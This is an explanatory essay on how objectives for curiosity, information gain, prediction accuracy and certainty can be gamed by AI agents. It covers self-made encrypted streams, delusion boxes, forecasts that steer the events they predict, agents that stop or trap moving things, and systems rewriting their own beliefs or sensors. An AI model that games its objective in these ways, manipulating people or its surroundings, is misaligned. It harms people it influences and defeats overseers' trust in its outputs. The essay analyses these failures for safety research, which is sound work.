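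Schmidhuber describes nothing in the drive that would make the system lose interest in the stream. He writes that it will focus on things that are "currently still incompressible but are expected to become compressible", and the stream fits this description as long as the system expects to get the key.

The device also yields nearly the maximum reward this objective allows. As long as the compressor never gets worse, it cannot save more bits than the system has taken in. Ordinary experience falls well short of that limit, because much of it is predictable when it arrives and much of the rest is noise that will never compress. Nearly every bit from the device looks random at first and later compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second for a lifetime of up to 3 billion seconds. At that rate, a billion-bit stream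 takes a little under three hours, and a lifetime could hold 300,000 such streams.

A system that understood this would have little reason to study nature. It would still have reasons to act on the world, because it would need to build and protect the device, and more sensors and storage would raise the limit on its reward. Musk's hope that curiosity would protect people has the same problem, because a machine with a secret key would supply more of this particular reward per bit observed than people would.

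### What an ideal learner would gain

The billion bits depend on the learner's limited computing power. An ideal Bayesian that knows how the encryption works, and knows that the message is all 1s, lacks only the key, so it starts with 256 bits of uncertainty. As the stream arrives, the Bayesian rules out every key that would have produced a different stream. After a few hundred bits, it has almost certainly identified the key and can predict the rest. It learns nothing new from the machine's later announcement. Its total expected information gain is at most 256 bits, however long the stream is.

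If the system's objective concerns a fixed question about something else, such as the two enzyme mechanisms, it gains nothing, because the key is independent of the mechanism.

A real computer cannot do what the ideal learner does, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to try. So the key gives the real learner information that was already in the evidence but that the learner could not extract. Rewarding this kind of learning can make sense. A mathematician who proves a theorem also learns something that followed from what she already knew, and an objective that gave no credit for that would exclude most of mathematics.

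In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a closely related objection to Steve Rayhawk. An agent uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short "seed" into a long sequence that looks random. It generates 2ⁿ bits from an n-bit seed it doesn't know, stores them, and then looks up the seed. If n = 30, the agent can then compress about 1.07 billion bits to the 30-bit seed and a short program.

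Looks then asks how the agent scores a description. If the score is only the program's length and ignores running time, the objection no longer applies. The agent could already describe the sequence with a short program that tries every seed against the first few bits, so learning the seed saves nothing. If the score also adds the logarithm of running time, as in Schmidhuber's "speed prior", learning the seed saves at most about log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for n = 30.

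However, Looks points out that Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents that cannot try every seed. This is a weakness in Rayhawk's example, because an ordinary computer could try all the 30-bit seeds in about 32 billion steps, only 30 times the number of bits in the sequence. Yudkowsky's device avoids this weakness because the length of its key doesn't depend on the length of the stream. Looks's method of counting would put the saving from a 256-bit key at only about 8 bits, but that figure assumes the learner can use a program that it could never finish running.

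### A flaw in the formula

A defender of Schmidhuber can reply that the device discredits his formula but not the value he was trying to capture. Someone who cares about understanding the world would conclude that they had learned nothing worth knowing from a billion decrypted 1s. Compression usually goes along with understanding, but the device allows compression without it.

The reply is correct, and Yudkowsky can accept it, because he used the example to show how hard it is to foresee what would maximise a formula. People imagining the best outcome tend to skip outcomes that seem silly to them, but an optimiser would not skip them for that reason. A machine that pursues compression progress is guided only by its formula, so its designers would need a better formula before the reply could reassure anyone.

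Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with a weight of zero for the pseudorandom sequence and a positive weight for things like human faces and the knowledge in books. He admits that the result is less elegant. The unweighted objective favors no subject matter, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want a system with no preferences about the world. The weights add a preference about which parts of the world are worth understanding, and a system that follows them has more reason to act on those parts than on others.

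A ban on learning from anything the system has made would be simpler, but it would exclude too much, including the composer's fugue and the physicist's experiment, since the physicist creates the data she learns from.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a self-improving system needs to judge what is worth studying before it spends effort on it, so it should try to predict future compression progress from past progress. In their analysis, the best general predictor is how recently the last improvement in compression occurred. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, the probability of a further improvement roughly halves with each extra bit of program complexity explored without one. They found the same pattern when they ran every program up to a certain length in three small programming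 systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them.

A system that followed this rule blindly would give up on an encrypted stream, because a long search would produce no savings. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber also allow a system to use what it knows about the content, and a system that built the device knows the key is coming. So the rule helps much more against noise the system comes across by accident than against a puzzle it has set for itself.

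Their theory contains a measure that the device cannot inflate. It is based on the shortest program that can produce the data within a given time, whether or not anyone has found that program. For the encrypted stream, a short, fast program containing the key exists from the beginning, so revealing the key does not change the measure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it is reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to this ideal. Encrypted data are a clear exception, since the ideal description is about 256 bits long and the best one a real system can find is a billion bits long.

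### Randomising a gate and then looking

Unlimited computing power does not entirely remove the incentive to manufacture things to learn. If an ideal Bayesian is rewarded for learning anything, it can flip a coin and look at the result, or gain 256 bits at a time by generating random keys and reading them.

Suppose a system knows that a gate is open. It arranges for a coin toss to set the gate to open or closed while it isn't watching, and then it looks. The two right-hand columns show two ways to score these steps.

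| Step | Entropy of the gate's position afterwards | Score if only the look counts | Score if added uncertainty also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system knows the gate is open | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The coin sets the gate, unseen | 1 bit | 0 | −1 |
| The system looks | 0 bits | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | +1 | 0 |

If only the information gained by looking counts, the system can repeat the cycle a hundred times and collect 100 bits while ending up knowing only as much about the gate as it did at the start. The earlier limit on total information gain does not apply, because it assumes the system can't change the answer to the question.

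The two scores differ in a general way. Let H₀ be the entropy at the start, Hₙ the entropy at the end, and A the total uncertainty that the system's actions add along the way. Then

Score from looks alone = H₀ − Hₙ + A

Score with the charge = H₀ − Hₙ

The first score rises with A, so it rewards making things uncertain, while the second does not contain A. The charge also gives the right answer when the system is already unsure. If it assigns a 90% probability to the gate being open, its entropy is 0.469 bits, and looking is worth that much. Tossing the coin first adds 0.531 bits, so the look is then worth 1 bit. If only the look is counted, the toss appears to more than double the value of looking. The charge subtracts the 0.531 bits that the toss added, which brings the total back to 0.469 bits.

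Rewarding entropy reduction can penalize a system for making itself uncertain, because entropy reduction can be negative. Relative entropy is never negative, so a system that receives it as a reward for every change in its beliefs would be rewarded for tossing a coin as well as for looking at the result.

A designer could easily make the mistake of counting what the system learns by looking at the coin but not the uncertainty added by tossing it. The usual formula compares the belief state just before an observation with the one just after it, and tossing the coin isn't an observation. A planner that considers only one step ahead would be safe by accident, because the toss earns nothing by itself. A planner that considers two steps ahead would toss the coin in order to look at it, and a reinforcement learner might do the same if it happened to try this during training.

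Penalizing a system for uncertainty raises the question of whether to penalize it for uncertainty it didn't create. If the system loses reward each time other people move the gate, it gains by keeping them away from it. A designer can avoid both problems by asking about a past moment, such as where the gate was at noon, because no later coin toss can affect the answer. But many scientific questions aren't about a particular time, and a system limited to questions about the past would have no reward for finding out what happens when it tries something new.

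### Noise and the laws of the environment

The coin is worth nothing to a system that wants to learn only how its environment works, provided it already knows that the coin is fair. Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent respond to randomness very differently for this reason. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare them in one framework. Each agent considers a set of possible environments, where environment ν has a weight w(ν) and gives an observation e the probability ν(e). The agent's overall probability for the observation is

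ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environments themselves are random. An *entropy-seeking* agent scores observations by how improbable they are, whatever the cause. Two versions are the Shannon agent, which uses −log ξ, and the Square agent, which uses −ξ. An *information-seeking* agent scores observations by how much they reduce the entropy of its weights over environments, and an observation changes those weights only if the environments assign it different probabilities.

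Suppose an agent can watch a screen that shows one of 16 patterns at random, or look round a corner where there may or may not be a wall. Every environment the agent considers gives each pattern a probability of 1/16. Each look at the screen is therefore worth 4 bits to the Shannon agent, however often it looks, and 0 bits to the information-seeking agent. Looking round the corner is worth 1 bit to both if a wall and no wall are equally likely, so the Shannon agent watches the screen while the information-seeking agent looks round the corner.

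Aslanides ran a test like this in 2016 with AIXIjs, the program he used for his maze experiments. He put a square that produced random observations next to the starting point. Both entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it for the rest of the run, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored as usual.

He also compared the agents in a maze without that trap. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time when an agent stood on it. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the share of reachable squares each agent had visited after 200 steps.

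| Agent | Each square modelled separately | Only the dispenser's location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 98.8% ± 0.9 | 77.2% ± 20.6 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 86.9% ± 7.8 | 66.2% ± 27.4 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 72.7% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 29.6 |

In the right-hand column, an agent that has found the dispenser knows everything about the maze. The entropy-seeking agents then stay on the dispenser, because its random payouts are the only unpredictable thing left. Each step there is worth 0.811 bits to the Shannon agent. For the information-seeking agent, all actions are worth 0, and the program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders. Aslanides attributes at least part of the information-seeking agent's lead in that column to this wandering, so the left-hand column is better evidence that information gain guides exploration well.

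The Shannon agent's poor result on the left has a different cause. Its reward grows without limit as an observation becomes less probable, and Aslanides thinks this led it to seek ever less likely events. The Square agent, whose reward has a limit, explored more. Both results come from a 100-cell maze with short planning horizons, so they illustrate the definitions but are weak evidence about larger systems.

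The same lesson had come up in Schmidhuber's own work. His first curious systems, in 1990, were rewarded in proportion to their prediction errors. He recounts that he changed this in 1991 to reward improvements in prediction, because a system that seeks errors will concentrate on whatever it can never learn to predict.

Information seeking protects an agent against noise only when the agent's model treats the noise as noise. Aslanides and colleagues note that if every environment an entropy-seeking agent considers is deterministic, it behaves like a knowledge seeker, because all its surprises come from not knowing which environment it is in. By the same reasoning, an information-seeking agent that believed the world to be deterministic would treat each coin toss as evidence about the world's exact laws and starting conditions, and the toss would again be worth 1 bit. Whether the coin-set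 gate is worth operating therefore depends on which hypotheses the designers choose.

### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper on delusion and survival, Ring and Orseau test a more direct way to manufacture experience. They give an agent a *delusion box*, a program that the agent can write however it likes and that processes observations from the outside world before the agent receives them. If the world produces an observation o and the agent has written the program d, the agent receives d(o).

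Three of the four agents in the paper have an obvious use for the box. An agent that seeks reward can write a program that always shows the maximum reward. An agent that recognises its goal by its observations can show itself those observations, and one that tries to predict its inputs can make them constant. Ring and Orseau hold that the knowledge-seeking agent has no such use for the box, because false observations don't help it find out which environment it is in.

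Information theory supports the claim that an agent cannot learn more by altering its observations with a program d that it wrote itself. The agent knows what d does, and a known function of an observation cannot give an ideal learner more information than the observation itself. Suppose there are four equally likely environments and each produces a different observation. The true observation then provides 2 bits of information. A program that always shows the same picture reduces this to 0, and one that merges the observations into two pairs reduces it to 1. Swapping the four observations around leaves it at 2, so the agent gains nothing by doing so.

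Like the ideal learner's 256-bit limit, this argument assumes unlimited computing power. A learner rewarded for compression progress could write a program that encrypts a dull view and releases the key the next day. Drawing the key at random and keeping it hidden until then would turn the delusion box into Yudkowsky's device. The result also applies to false inputs, but whether an agent could change its probabilities directly is a separate question.

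Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, qualifies the contrast between knowledge seekers and other agents. He argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself if it infers a model of its environment from its history and computes its utility from that model instead of from the raw observations. A delivery robot that knows about the box can write a program that shows it a thousand delivered parcels, but its model will include the program and predict that running it won't deliver any more parcels. Hibbard accepts that the designers must specify in advance what the agent should look for in its model, so the method won't work in every environment. Where it does work, a robot that wants parcels delivered gains as little from the box as one that wants knowledge.

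## Whether rewarding accuracy or certainty favours a more predictable world

A system rewarded for learning needs something it doesn't yet know, whereas one rewarded for accuracy or certainty does better when there is less to get wrong. The second system can therefore improve its score by understanding the world better or by making the world simpler. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal acknowledged that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions would be a concern, because good strategies for doing so might involve making the world more predictable.

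Even a system that only answers questions can have this effect, because people act on its answers. A robot or software agent can also rearrange its surroundings directly.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of the thing it predicts. A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up and helps the forecast come true. A collision warning makes the predicted collision less likely, because the driver brakes.

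Proper scoring rules lose their guarantee when a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster can announce a probability of either 50% or 99% for some event, and whichever number it announces will become the real probability. Both forecasts would be honest. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 1 bit for announcing 50% and 0.081 bits for announcing 99%, so a system that maximises its expected score announces 99% and makes the event almost certain. If an announcement of 1% would also come true, its expected penalty would be 0.081 bits too, so the score would favour both extremes equally.

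Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows the logarithmic score for those three forecasts and two others.

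| Announced probability of a run | Real probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.435 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.364 bits |

An announcement of about 97% scores best. It overstates the risk and makes a run very likely at a bank that would have had a 90% chance of avoiding one if the newspaper had announced 10%. Exaggeration raises the score because a small departure from 90% reduces accuracy only slightly, while the extra alarm makes the outcome easier to predict.

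### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tested whether fines could keep forecasters honest. In one of his models, an event has an original probability p, and the announcement pulls it a fraction α of the way towards itself. An auditor may catch a forecaster who announces something other than p, and the expected fine is ½k times the square of the gap. If the forecaster receives a quadratic score, its best announcement is

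p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α + k)

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. Take an event with an original probability of 70% and an α of 0.25. Without fines, the best announcement is 80%, which raises the real probability to 72.5%. With k = 9, the best announcement is 71%. Larger fines bring it closer to 70%, but no finite fine brings it all the way. Chan proved that the same failure occurs under every strictly proper score, unless the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

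Chan's other model covers forecasts that pull an event's probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. Forecasters then have an incentive to understate their confidence. This result is harder to interpret, because if the original probability were 80%, announcing it would lower the real probability to 69%. Chan treats any departure from the original probability as manipulation, but he admits that real cases can be less clear-cut.

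Chan proposes paying a flat fee for every forecast and using audits to fine forecasters whose forecasts differ from p. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event and has a reason to report p. But the auditor has to be able to tell how far the forecast was from p, and Chan says it is unclear how anyone would impose such a fine on an algorithm.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the error against the probability that results from the announcement. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react and that the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. For a broad class of randomly drawn reactions, they proved that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. They also put a limit on the error. For a quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the limit works out as

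|announced probability − real probability| ≤ α / 2

where α is now the most that the real probability can move for each point of change in the announcement. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the event by at most one point, the forecast can be wrong by at most five percentage points.

A forecaster with a small error can still have a large influence. One restricted to the bank's three fixed points would be perfectly accurate, yet could decide whether the risk of a run was 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues found that for yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for the same misreport then has to be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, and the score still favours some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

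They also simulated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, and 948 runs finished. On average, the announced probabilities were a distance of 0.100 from the real ones (the square root of the summed squared differences) and 0.152 from the fixed point. Sizeable errors are therefore common in the model, but the simulated reactions were not based on measurements of real people.

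### How training can reward influence

These results are about a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when maximising its score. Training on a log of past events, like the one from Emily's garden, doesn't directly reward that. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways this behaviour could still arise. A model might search possible answers for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might select among trained versions by their results, or a model trained only on history might generalise unexpectedly once it can affect events.

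Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested selection among versions in a deliberately simple problem. A learner has to predict two random numbers that each average 0, so the accurate prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. If both numbers start with a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Repeatedly predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second adds about 0.25 to the error on the first but soon eliminates the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

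Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent made the accurate predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They kept the same measure of error, but many learners now made the false prediction that simplified the problem. Gradient descent adjusted each prediction only for its immediate error, whereas the selection step compared learners after their predictions had affected later data. This kind of selection would violate LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance.

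A simulated news recommender showed a similar pattern. Its performance was measured by how well it predicted users' clicks, and its recommendations could change users' interests. Those interests drifted earlier, faster and further with population-based training than without it. The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase drift even when the objective stays the same. It doesn't show how much drift occurs on real news sites, because Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the simulation.

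They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

### Removing the reward for influence

One remedy is to hold people's reaction fixed while choosing the forecast. The forecaster announces a probability, observes the real probability that results, announces that number next time, and repeats the process. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if this process settles on a forecast, that forecast is a fixed point. In the bank example, a first announcement of 50% leads to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while a first announcement of 70% leads to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. The final forecasts are honest, and the score doesn't affect which of the two results occurs. But an unlucky first announcement can still cause a run.

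Hudson's method is for forecasts that inform a decision. Someone choosing between two actions could ask what would happen after each one. The forecasts can affect which action the person takes, but not what happens after that. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the person takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −1. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the person takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.811 because that action's result is easier to predict.

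Competition removes this incentive. Two forecasters each receive their own score minus their rival's, and the person believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one forecaster is honest and the other makes the false 20% claim. The person still takes the first action. The false forecast has an expected score of −1.322, against −1 for the honest one, so the dishonest forecaster expects to lose 0.322. Making the world easier to predict wouldn't help either forecaster, because it would raise both scores equally.

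Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this contest, the person takes the best action and both forecasters give honest forecasts for that action. He also proved that only zero-sum scores can achieve this without favouring particular actions or outcomes. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained without competition learned to steer users towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions. The benefit to users levelled off, whereas it kept rising when forecasters were trained with competition.

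The method covers only influence that passes through the listed actions. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, and a forecast could still affect what the professor orders.

### Asking about a world in which nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already proposed a way to keep the forecaster's influence out of its reward. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. On rare random occasions, called *erasures*, nobody sees its answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. On all other occasions, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is therefore

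R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 during an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting the value it would expect if nobody read its answer. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because it never receives a reward when there are any. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

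Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if its forecast went unread, but if the forecast was published, it made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast figure. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast went unread. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

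So the oracle gives accurate answers about a world that its readers don't live in, which is what they need for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a danger ought to be self-negating, since people ask for it in order to prevent the danger.

The design also limits which questions are useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment during erasures. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the system that checks its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide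 real answers. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

The Scientist AI's designers took this approach in 2025, when they suggested asking for the probability of an event assuming that the AI's output had no influence. In LawZero's 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues instead ask what the probability of an event would be if the predictor gave q as its answer. The predictor would be trained on this question for many values of q. In the bank example, it would have to predict that announcing 5% leads to a real probability of 8.5%, that announcing 10% leads to 10%, and so on. People could then see how each announcement would affect the bank. The predictor could forecast its own influence without being trained towards any particular influence.

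Someone would still have to choose among the forecasts that would come true if announced. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer with the highest entropy, the rule would choose 60% for the bank rather than 10%, making a run six times as likely. Such a rule removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but the result can still be harmful.

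Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately "remains an open problem". One difficulty in the bank example is that the newspaper publishes only one forecast each time, so its records don't show how the same readers would have reacted to a different one.

### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

An agent that can act doesn't need readers to make its world predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for encountering what they already expected. Each agent keeps an estimate p of how often it meets different states of its environment, and a new state s earns

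reward = log p(s)

This is the logarithmic score again, but the agent can now raise it by changing which states occur. Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless someone intervenes. In Tetris, for example, falling blocks pile up unless the player clears them by completing rows. The agent received no reward for clearing rows, but a nearly empty board is a familiar state. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did as well as an agent trained on the game's own reward. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks and did worse over time.

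In simulated robotics tasks, the surprise-avoiding agent braced itself at the edge of a cliff and stayed on a pedestal while objects hit it. The novelty-seeking agents learned to fall in many different ways. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent given an added bonus for exploration searched for the doors to a safe room. The search exposed it to more surprise early on but much less later.

Berseth and colleagues also compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with that of random play. In Tetris, entropy was 11.9 lower for the surprise-avoiding agent and 1.5 higher for a novelty seeker. In a Doom scenario where the player faces a line of enemies, it was 43.1 lower for the surprise-avoiding agent and 0.3 lower for the novelty seeker. A follow-up study, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), added a small reward for low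 surprise to a system that influences energy use in a simulation, and energy use became more consistent.

All these results look beneficial because order was useful in the environments the researchers chose. The same reward that favours clearing a Tetris board would also favour clearing a street of people whose movements are hard to predict.

### Watching things and stopping them

An agent with a limited view can also avoid surprise by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested this in two simulated rooms, one empty and the other containing moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. When rewarded for low surprise in what it saw, the agent often hid in the empty room.

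They then tried rewards based on the agent's beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts out of view. Their main reward was

−D(current belief ‖ average belief so far)

where D is relative entropy. This reward is highest when the agent's current beliefs match the beliefs it has held throughout the trial, so it favours a world that stays the same. A reward for certainty alone is more tolerant. An agent that knows a train timetable can be certain where a train is without stopping it, but under the main reward it could gain by stopping the train anyway.

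Rhinehart and colleagues tested these rewards in the two rooms, in a 3D room with a bouncing box, and in a Doom arena with approaching monsters. They trained each agent three times for 5 million steps and evaluated it over 150 trials. Agents with the main reward found and stopped the particles and the box, and shot the monsters. The agent rewarded for certainty also shot monsters, but fewer than the agent rewarded for making its beliefs familiar. Agents rewarded for information gain mostly found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view.

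A simplified version of the two rooms shows why. Suppose two particles each jump at random between two places at every step, and the agent can see only one particle at a time.

| Plan | Information gained per step | Uncertainty left after each look |
|---|---|---|
| Watch one particle | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stop both particles | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for certainty does better by stopping both particles, while one rewarded for information gain does better by watching them move, because a stationary particle gives it no more information. When Rhinehart and colleagues combined information gain with a reward for familiar beliefs, the agent often trapped the box against a wall without freezing it. They suggest this was because a box that could still bounce a little provided more information.

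The experiments used small networks in simple simulations, so the results are better evidence about which behaviour each objective rewards than about what a current AI system would do. Based on these results, Rhinehart and colleagues warned that agents rewarded for a stable world might learn to trap or disable other robots, and to trap or destroy living things, unless cooperation seemed a better way to avoid uncertainty.

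Rewarding information gain does not make an agent harmless either. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that such an agent may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, because it can learn more from them than from doing nothing. It may therefore have reason to stop people from making its environment less chaotic.

Rewarding information gain can also reward simplification, depending on how the designer counts the gain. In the earlier example of the gate, a system rewarded only for what it learns by looking benefits when other people make the gate's position uncertain. If it also loses reward when its uncertainty rises, it may do better to lock the gate.

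The system has no such incentive with the two enzyme mechanisms, because it cannot change which one is real. It can become more accurate or more certain about them only through evidence, unless it can alter its beliefs in some other way.

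## Whether the objective can be met by altering the beliefs themselves

A system stores its beliefs as numbers in a computer's memory. If its actions can reach that memory, it could raise a score for certainty by rewriting the numbers, without learning anything. Researchers call this kind of shortcut *wireheading*. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program would try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one would find that it could modify its sensors to report the maximum reward.

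### Setting a credence to 1

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it with a cup. A system gives heads a probability, or *credence*, of 50%. It can lift the cup and look, or it can change its stored credence in heads to 1. The table compares these options by the remaining entropy and by squared error, which the system can average in two ways.

| What the system does | Entropy afterwards | Expected squared error, by its present beliefs | Expected squared error, by its later beliefs |
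|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Looks at the coin | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Sets its credence in heads to 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |

Editing the belief and looking at the coin each remove a full bit of entropy, so entropy doesn't distinguish them. Expected error does, if it is calculated from the system's present beliefs. Those beliefs give tails a 50% chance, and if the coin shows tails, a credence of 1 in heads has an error of 1. The edit therefore has an expected error of 0.5, twice that of doing nothing. After the edit the system would be certain of heads, so the expected error calculated from its new beliefs would be 0.

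In symbols, if P is the present belief state and q the later one, the two averages are

By present beliefs: Σ P(θ) × loss(q, θ)

By later beliefs: Σ q(θ) × loss(q, θ)

If the loss comes from a proper scoring rule and no new evidence arrives, the first sum is lowest when q equals P, so no edit can lower it. Under the logarithmic score, an edit raises this sum by D(P ‖ q), which is 2.33 bits for a change from 50% to 99%. The second sum under this score is the entropy of q, which is 0 when q is certain of any one outcome.

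A system that judges by its present beliefs still has a reason to learn. It expects that looking at the coin will make its belief match the side showing, so it expects a look to remove all its error. The edit changes its belief regardless of how the coin landed. When later beliefs come from Bayes' rule, the two averages agree over the possible results, and for the enzyme run both are 0.469 bits under the logarithmic score. Designers can therefore use entropy as a stand-in for expected accuracy, but only while the system cannot write to its own memory.

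Writing a 1 into memory doesn't change the coin, whereas in the case of Emily's bribe in the garden, a change of belief changed the facts. A system that pursues accuracy through its actions therefore also has no reason to make this edit. But that depends on which beliefs the system uses to evaluate the edit. After the edit, returning to 50% would raise the expected error from 0 to 0.25 according to the new beliefs, so the altered system has no reason to repair itself.

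A system rewarded for information gain that knows the coin shows heads could erase that belief, go back to 50–50 and look again. As with the randomised gate, each look adds 1 bit to the reward unless the designers penalise the added uncertainty, but here only the system's memory changes. Judging the erasure by the system's present beliefs also removes the incentive, because by those beliefs it raises the expected error from 0 to 0.25.

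Everitt and Hutter propose a restriction based on the rule that an agent cannot expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose an agent is 50–50 about whether its evaluator likes the present state of the world. If it rigs its sensor to always report approval and treats the report as real evidence, its later confidence that the evaluator approves will always be 100%. The restriction allows only actions after which the agent expects the same readings an unrigged sensor would give. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's average later belief then equals its present one, and that it gains nothing by rigging the sensor.

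That condition works for their agent because expected utility is linear in beliefs, so only the average matters. It would not be enough for an objective that rewards certainty. A system could pick heads or tails at random and set its credence in that side to 1. Its average later credence in heads would still be 50% and its entropy would fall by one bit, but its expected squared error, judged by its present beliefs, would be 0.5. To rule out this edit, a designer has to check both the average of the later beliefs and whether they will match the coin.

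### Language models trained on their own confidence

During training, there is usually no earlier belief state to check against. The training process repeatedly measures a score and adjusts the system to raise it. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models this way, using the model's own confidence as the score. They wanted to avoid the cost of collecting correct answers, and they relied on the observation that a model is more often right when it is more confident.

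A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token it gives a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward *self-certainty*, which is the average over an answer's tokens of

D(U ‖ p)

where p is the model's prediction and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0 and a 90–10 prediction 0.737 bits, whichever token is correct. In their method, Intuitor, the model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes the answers with above-average self-certainty more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

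Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with the same training procedure using correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Trained on self-certainty | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
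| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

These are real improvements in test scores, but part of the gain came from better presentation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, sorted one model's answers to MATH500 by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format. Before training, 291 were right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, 289 were right and only one of them was in the wrong format, so the number that was both right and properly presented rose from 260 to 288 although the model solved no more problems. After 40 steps, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The text of the paper gives 235, but the breakdown in its table adds up to 261.)

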